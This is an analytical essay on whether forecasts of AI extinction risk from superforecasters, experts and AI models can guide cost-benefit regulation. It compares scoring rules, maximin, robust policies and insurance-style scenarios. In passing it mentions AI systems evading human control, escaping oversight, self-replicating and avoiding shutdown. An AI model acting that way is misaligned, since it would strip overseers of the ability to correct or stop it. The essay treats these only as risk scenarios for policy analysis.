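Forecasters who can't explain an estimate might still cite their accurate past forecasts as a reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument fails for rare events, because exaggerating the probability of such events barely changes ordinary accuracy scores.

They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the fully truthful one had a 95% chance of scoring better. Under the Brier score, another common measure, each would need to make about a trillion.

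These figures depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates the probability of ordinary rare events. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds on one point, because researchers couldn't show that skill at judging, say, unlikely coups carries over to judging the risk of extinction from AI.

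They also worry that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to report higher probabilities. This matters less for cost-benefit analysis than it seems, because the estimate that gets the best expected score is also the right one for calculating an expected loss. For someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 2%, that estimate is about 1%.

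### Uncertainty cuts both ways

Another reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it has no reference class or theory behind it either.

They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit freedom, so they examine only why the estimates might be too high, not why they might be too low. This is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't show which choice is safer. An agency that rejects even the cheap rule in the break-even example must still believe that the risk is tiny or that the rule would barely reduce it.

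The argument is therefore strongest against a costly restriction that an agency justifies mainly with an elicited probability, and much weaker against a cheap precaution.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also accepted forecasts of nearer and more clearly defined events, such as AI's effects on the economy, where forecasters can build a relevant track record.

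Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are sceptical of these probabilities, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, to become central to managing the risks. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it repeatedly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

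The economist and columnist Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that "P(doom)", the popular name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, is hard to check. We usually hold forecasters to account by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting, but that is little use if the event would kill everyone. Smaller disasters are easier to check, and Harford thinks they may tell us something about larger ones. But even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. An agency that knew only the level of AI risk would have a similar problem.

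Some people who think the risk is very high also dislike putting a number on it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of them, suggesting that people instead ask each other what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin seems to avoid the problem of unreliable estimates because it does not use the probability of any outcome. An agency using it compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends maximin for AI if the risks are too uncertain to quantify and there is a nontrivial chance of catastrophe. If regulation would then meaningfully reduce that chance, he thinks the agency should act now instead of waiting for better numbers.

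Tokson says AI meets the second condition because most AI experts put the probability of extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or higher. That matches only the answers to the AI Impacts question about failing to control AI. On the main version of the question, at least half of respondents gave 5% or less.

Deciding which risks are "nontrivial" also requires probabilities. If an agency ignores extinction risks below 1% by 2100, AI qualifies under the experts' estimate of 3% but not under the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the threshold is 0.1%, AI qualifies under both. This needs less precision than a full cost-benefit analysis, but the agency still has to trust someone's estimate. Without a threshold, maximin gives absurd results. It would reject the hypothetical heart drug in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), which would save thousands of lives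 but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed.

Restricting AI can also have a catastrophic worst outcome. Suppose a government is deciding whether to halt advanced AI development. The worst outcome of allowing it is that AI kills everyone. The worst outcome of halting it might be that a pandemic kills everyone when AI-designed medicines would have stopped it. Maximin can't rank these options, even if one outcome is a thousand times more likely than the other. It favours the halt only if the government dismisses the pandemic as too unlikely to count, which is a judgement about probability.

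Tokson's argument looks stronger for modest rules, but it has the same problem. He supported California's proposed SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Such requirements seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Extinction would remain possible with or without the bill, though, so the worst outcomes are again the same. The natural reason to prefer the bill is that it makes extinction less likely, and maximin doesn't take likelihood into account.

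Phillips-Robins considers several forms of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against extreme threats even when they can't calculate the odds, but rejects it in favour of quantified cost-benefit analysis. Like other supporters of such analysis, he argues that even doing nothing is an implicit bet. But we can infer less from that bet than he suggests. An official who turns down a rule may think the risk is low or that the rule won't work, and having to decide doesn't make either belief reliable.

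He also wants agencies to make a plausible case in words, because the arithmetic can give implausible results for extreme risks. If very large disasters are common enough relative to smaller ones, standard economic assumptions can make the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. A tiny chance of preventing extinction can also outweigh the near certainty of saving thousands of people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

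Phillips-Robins proposes treating enormous claimed benefits with suspicion. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be right, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the analysis. This is a useful check on the break-even example, where cutting risk by 0.0006 percentage points was enough to justify a $20 billion rule. Such a low threshold does little to justify the rule if the agency can't describe how it would prevent a catastrophe.

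### Measures that suit high and low estimates

An agency can also look for measures that are worth having whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

A requirement to report serious AI incidents passes this test at little cost. If the risk of catastrophe is high, reports of systems evading human control could give regulators an early warning. Even if the risk is low, the reports help regulators deal with fraud, accidents and cyberattacks.

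A ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fails because it could reduce one danger but increase another. If superintelligent AI might escape control, it helps to keep the technology in a few companies that governments can watch. But if the main danger is people misusing more ordinary AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a ban makes things worse by concentrating the market, leaving many products with the same vulnerabilities, and limiting safety research to a few companies' staff. Actively promoting open models also fails, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

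People with very different forecasts can agree on measures of the first kind. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress to superintelligence. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to build technical expertise and strengthen protections for whistleblowers. The think tank CFG took a more systematic approach in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, testing policies against five scenarios and choosing twenty that performed well in all of them.

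This is the most practical alternative, but it tends to select mild measures. If the risk is 3% or higher, incident reports and audits might remove only a small part of it, and a costly restriction that fails the test could still be the best option. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, disputes that governments can label some risks "speculative" and give them lower priority. The choice of scenarios also affects the result, because leaving one out treats it as too unlikely to plan for.

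### Asking insurers to price scenarios

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the difficulty begins before anyone estimates a probability, because many possible AI disasters haven't occurred to anyone yet. They propose a repeated process:

- An agency, which could be a government body, insurer or non-profit, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
- Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
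- The agency combines their answers with evidence from real events, publishes the result, and writes another story.

Their model is an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government described a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a specified amount of radioactive caesium, exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta in a light wind from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

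Insurers can answer that because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But the exercise is mainly about losses, and Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities. Underwriters have no claims history for an AI takeover, so the lack of a reference class is as much a problem for them as for the XPT's forecasters. Insurers usually learn from the money they lose when they underestimate a risk, but they couldn't learn this way about extinction because no insurer would survive it.

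So the proposal largely moves the problem to the underwriters, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it can't eliminate the deepest uncertainty. Adding up the scenarios also leaves out every disaster that nobody has imagined, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. The proposal would keep the writers and the underwriters independent, which may reduce the effect of vivid stories on the estimates.

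The stories may be more useful than the prices. Carpenter and colleagues want to use them to identify earlier actions that would have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. An agency could ask how often a rule on AI models or laboratory access would stop that plan, and could test parts of the answer. This would give the agency some evidence of the rule's effect, even if nobody can say how likely the attack is.

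## Is there evidence for preferring one estimate, or for combining them?

An agency that uses elicited probabilities despite these objections still has to decide whose to use. The usual argument for superforecasters is their forecasting record, and for experts it is their knowledge of AI. The XPT partly tests both arguments, because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by September 2025.

### Accuracy so far

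Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

On AI, everyone expected too little. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened:

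| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but this is a weak reason to prefer their extinction estimate. All four outcomes depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one test than to four. They also concern what AI can do, and predicting that correctly doesn't show that someone can predict whether AI will kill everyone. In climate technology, forecasters who expected fast progress were wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts had predicted $3.50 and the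 superforecasters $4.50.

The results don't favor the superforecasters' estimates either. The reason to trust superforecasters on AI extinction is that they forecast better than experts, but they didn't do so in this tournament. Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so accuracy gives a regulator little reason to prefer one view of that risk over another. This is a limited test, since many of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters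 gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Predicting other people's answers

In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If that skill carries over to predicting the distant future, this is a reason to lean towards the superforecasters' lower estimates.

The institute's summary with Hadshar says that people who do well at reciprocal scoring tend to be accurate over short periods, but that it is unclear whether they are over long ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who support the method, argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it would be worth using even if it only improved planning over one to five years.

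The scores may also partly reflect how common a person's view was. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 25% and assumes that other thoughtful people roughly agree will score badly when most of them give low numbers, even if 25% is correct.

Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. This fits the pattern in the forecasts, because the same participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The explanation gives some reason to suspect the highest estimates, but sceptics are also in little danger of being proved wrong about 2100.

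### Estimates from before the recent progress

The XPT closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. Assuming AGI by then raised their extinction estimate from 0.225% to 1%.

Superforecasters now consider AGI much more likely than they did before. In LEAP's Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, their median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI does arrive, their median year is 2047. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

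Part of the rise from 13% to 80% comes from a later deadline and an easier target. The 2022 definition covered all human labour, or an equally profound transformation, while LEAP's covers only mainly non-physical occupations. In every one of these, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. LEAP's question is also whether most of its panellists will agree that such a system exists, and LEAP's superforecasters are a different sample from the XPT's.

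Still, their views have moved. LEAP twice asked the same people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the extinction estimate:

probability of extinction = (chance of AGI × risk with AGI) + (chance of no AGI × risk without AGI)

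The superforecasters' 2022 answers fit this formula if the risk without AGI is about 0.11%, since 13% × 1% plus 87% × 0.11% comes to 0.225%. If they now gave AGI by 2070 a 60% chance and changed nothing else, their extinction estimate would rise to about 0.64%, nearly three times as high. This is only a guide, because group medians don't have to satisfy the formula. But an agency using 0.38% today is probably using a lower number than the same superforecasters would now give. Updating the probability of AGI alone wouldn't take them to the experts' 3%, because the formula gives only 1% even if AGI is certain.

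Some superforecasters also gave low estimates while expecting powerful AI. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12% but gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. Their disagreement with the experts was clearly not about whether powerful AI would arrive. However, the organisers had picked them for their scepticism, so they don't represent superforecasters in general.

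### Why debate did not settle it

That collaboration was later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The sceptics and the people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

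The two groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. This is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising one could close more. The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many AI capabilities were weaker cruxes, which suggests that a few more years of rapid progress won't be enough to produce agreement.

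McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, got similar results with eight superforecasters. They scored questions by how much the answer was expected to change a forecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. A question whose answer reveals whether extinction happens would score 100%. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. Whether developers would have to shut down a power-seeking AI at a cost of over $5 million scored 1.6%, and popular questions from forecasting websites scored under 0.3%. This is a problem for a regulator hoping that better evidence will settle the matter in time, because the evidence these superforecasters would find most informative would come only after a disaster.

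In the adversarial collaboration, the groups came much closer on a broader question. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would have severe negative effects within a thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. They mostly disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This agreement is of little use in a cost-benefit analysis, because at a 3% discount rate a dollar of benefit 400 years from now is worth less than a thousandth of a cent.

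The groups started from different views of history. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned participants had in mind the example of humans, whose arrival wiped out large mammals on most continents, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary argued that if an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad one. The XPT results weaken this point because they give little reason to think that such records predict accuracy on AI.

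Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Comparing these groups therefore can't separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of belonging to a community that worries about it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own sample.

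A wider survey suggests that experts' answers depend on which experts are asked. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Their beliefs formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Safety researchers and industry professionals also differed on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 and 3.57 respectively on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

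The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, including their own survival. Learning these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. The response rate was 10%, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the survey is better evidence that subgroups differ than of how much they differ.

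### How much the wording matters

Wording moderately affected answers in the AI Impacts surveys, since the median answer to the narrower question, about failing to control AI, was twice the median answer to the broader one.

The effect was far larger when the XPT researchers compared percentages with odds in a test on the public. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell similarly. But the researchers both asked for odds and showed people examples of very unlikely events, and either change could have lowered the answers. Without a similar test on experts and superforecasters, nobody knows how much smaller the effect on them would be.

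Estimates can also look comparable when they define catastrophe differently. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts gave a 20% chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. AI could gain a weapons capability without killing anyone, whereas LEAP's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 covers only events that kill about 800 million people or more. An agency therefore can't treat the 20% as a high estimate of the event LEAP asked about.

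To combine LEAP's catastrophe estimates under slow and rapid AI progress, an analyst needs the probability of each scenario, which LEAP's question about the scenarios doesn't provide. LEAP asked its panel what share of panellists would say in December 2030 that the world best matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

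### Combining the estimates

Without good evidence for preferring either group's estimate, an agency might average the two. The arithmetic mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7%, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.1%.

The arithmetic mean is the natural choice for calculating an expected loss. Suppose an agency thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right and values extinction at $3.4 quadrillion, as before. The expected loss is about $13 trillion using the superforecasters' estimate and $102 trillion using the experts'. The average is about $57 trillion, which corresponds to the arithmetic mean probability of 1.7%. The geometric mean is 1.1%, which is above the lower estimate and below the higher one by the same factor of 2.8. Using it makes sense if each group is making a noisy measurement of the same quantity and tends to be wrong by a factor, not by a fixed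 number of percentage points.

The choice of how to average the estimates could decide whether some rules pass a cost-benefit test. A rule that removed 1% of the risk would be worth about $575 billion using the arithmetic mean and $363 billion using the geometric mean.

Averaging two medians also hides most of the disagreement, since the reports' medians don't depend on how high the highest answers are. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 30%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 3.1%. The XPT's answers are similarly lopsided. When its AI extinction forecasts are converted to annual risks and zeros are left out, the mean across all participants is about nine times the median and 22 times the geometric mean. An analyst who uses the mean, as expected value reasoning suggests, therefore relies heavily on a few very worried people. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because a single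 zero makes it zero, and seven participants answered zero.

Some evidence favors combining forecasts. On the XPT's resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But those were short-run questions, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, so an average of their forecasts would have underestimated it too.

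A combined estimate also depends on the weights. Weighting the two groups' medians equally gives 1.7%, but weighting them by the number of people who answered gives 1.0%, because three times as many superforecasters as experts took part. The second estimate therefore depends partly on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. The accuracy results don't suggest a better set of weights.

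### Forecasts by AI models

AI models could in principle provide a third opinion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. ForecastBench uses questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction websites. A system from Cassi AI was the first AI to score above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction websites.

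Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its objections are sound:

- The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute itself says its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.
- They worked largely alone and rarely updated, although superforecasters normally do better in teams.
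- Some systems may mostly copy the markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch adds that the newer models and the superforecasters answered entirely different questions. He wants a contest with the same questions, information and start time, and points out that nobody has run one on problems with sparse data, such as emerging technology. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

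Even if AI models undisputedly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, we would learn little about the risk of extinction from AI. A system can join the benchmark's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts, so the benchmark measures skill on questions that resolve quickly. Among the XPT's human participants, this skill had no clear relationship with views on long-run risk, and there is no evidence that it is more informative in AI models.

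The institute has nevertheless begun publishing AI models' estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates weekly. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. At the launch in September 2026 there were four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the headline figure is the median of their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, shown here beside the human medians:

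| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The models' estimates are very close to those of the XPT's AI experts, but an agency shouldn't count this as independent support. Models that search the web can find the experts' published forecasts, and the models and experts also learned from much of the same writing about AI risk. The models' estimates for 2050 also differ by a factor of five, from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

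AIRO's conditional forecasts may prove more useful, because models can answer hundreds of variations of a question. Each model predicted the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then estimated the risk again assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This assumption raised the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. Like LEAP's scenarios, it describes faster AI progress, not the effect of a rule. The institute's white paper also includes preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios, which are closer to what a cost-benefit analysis needs, but these too come from models that nobody has tested on comparable questions.
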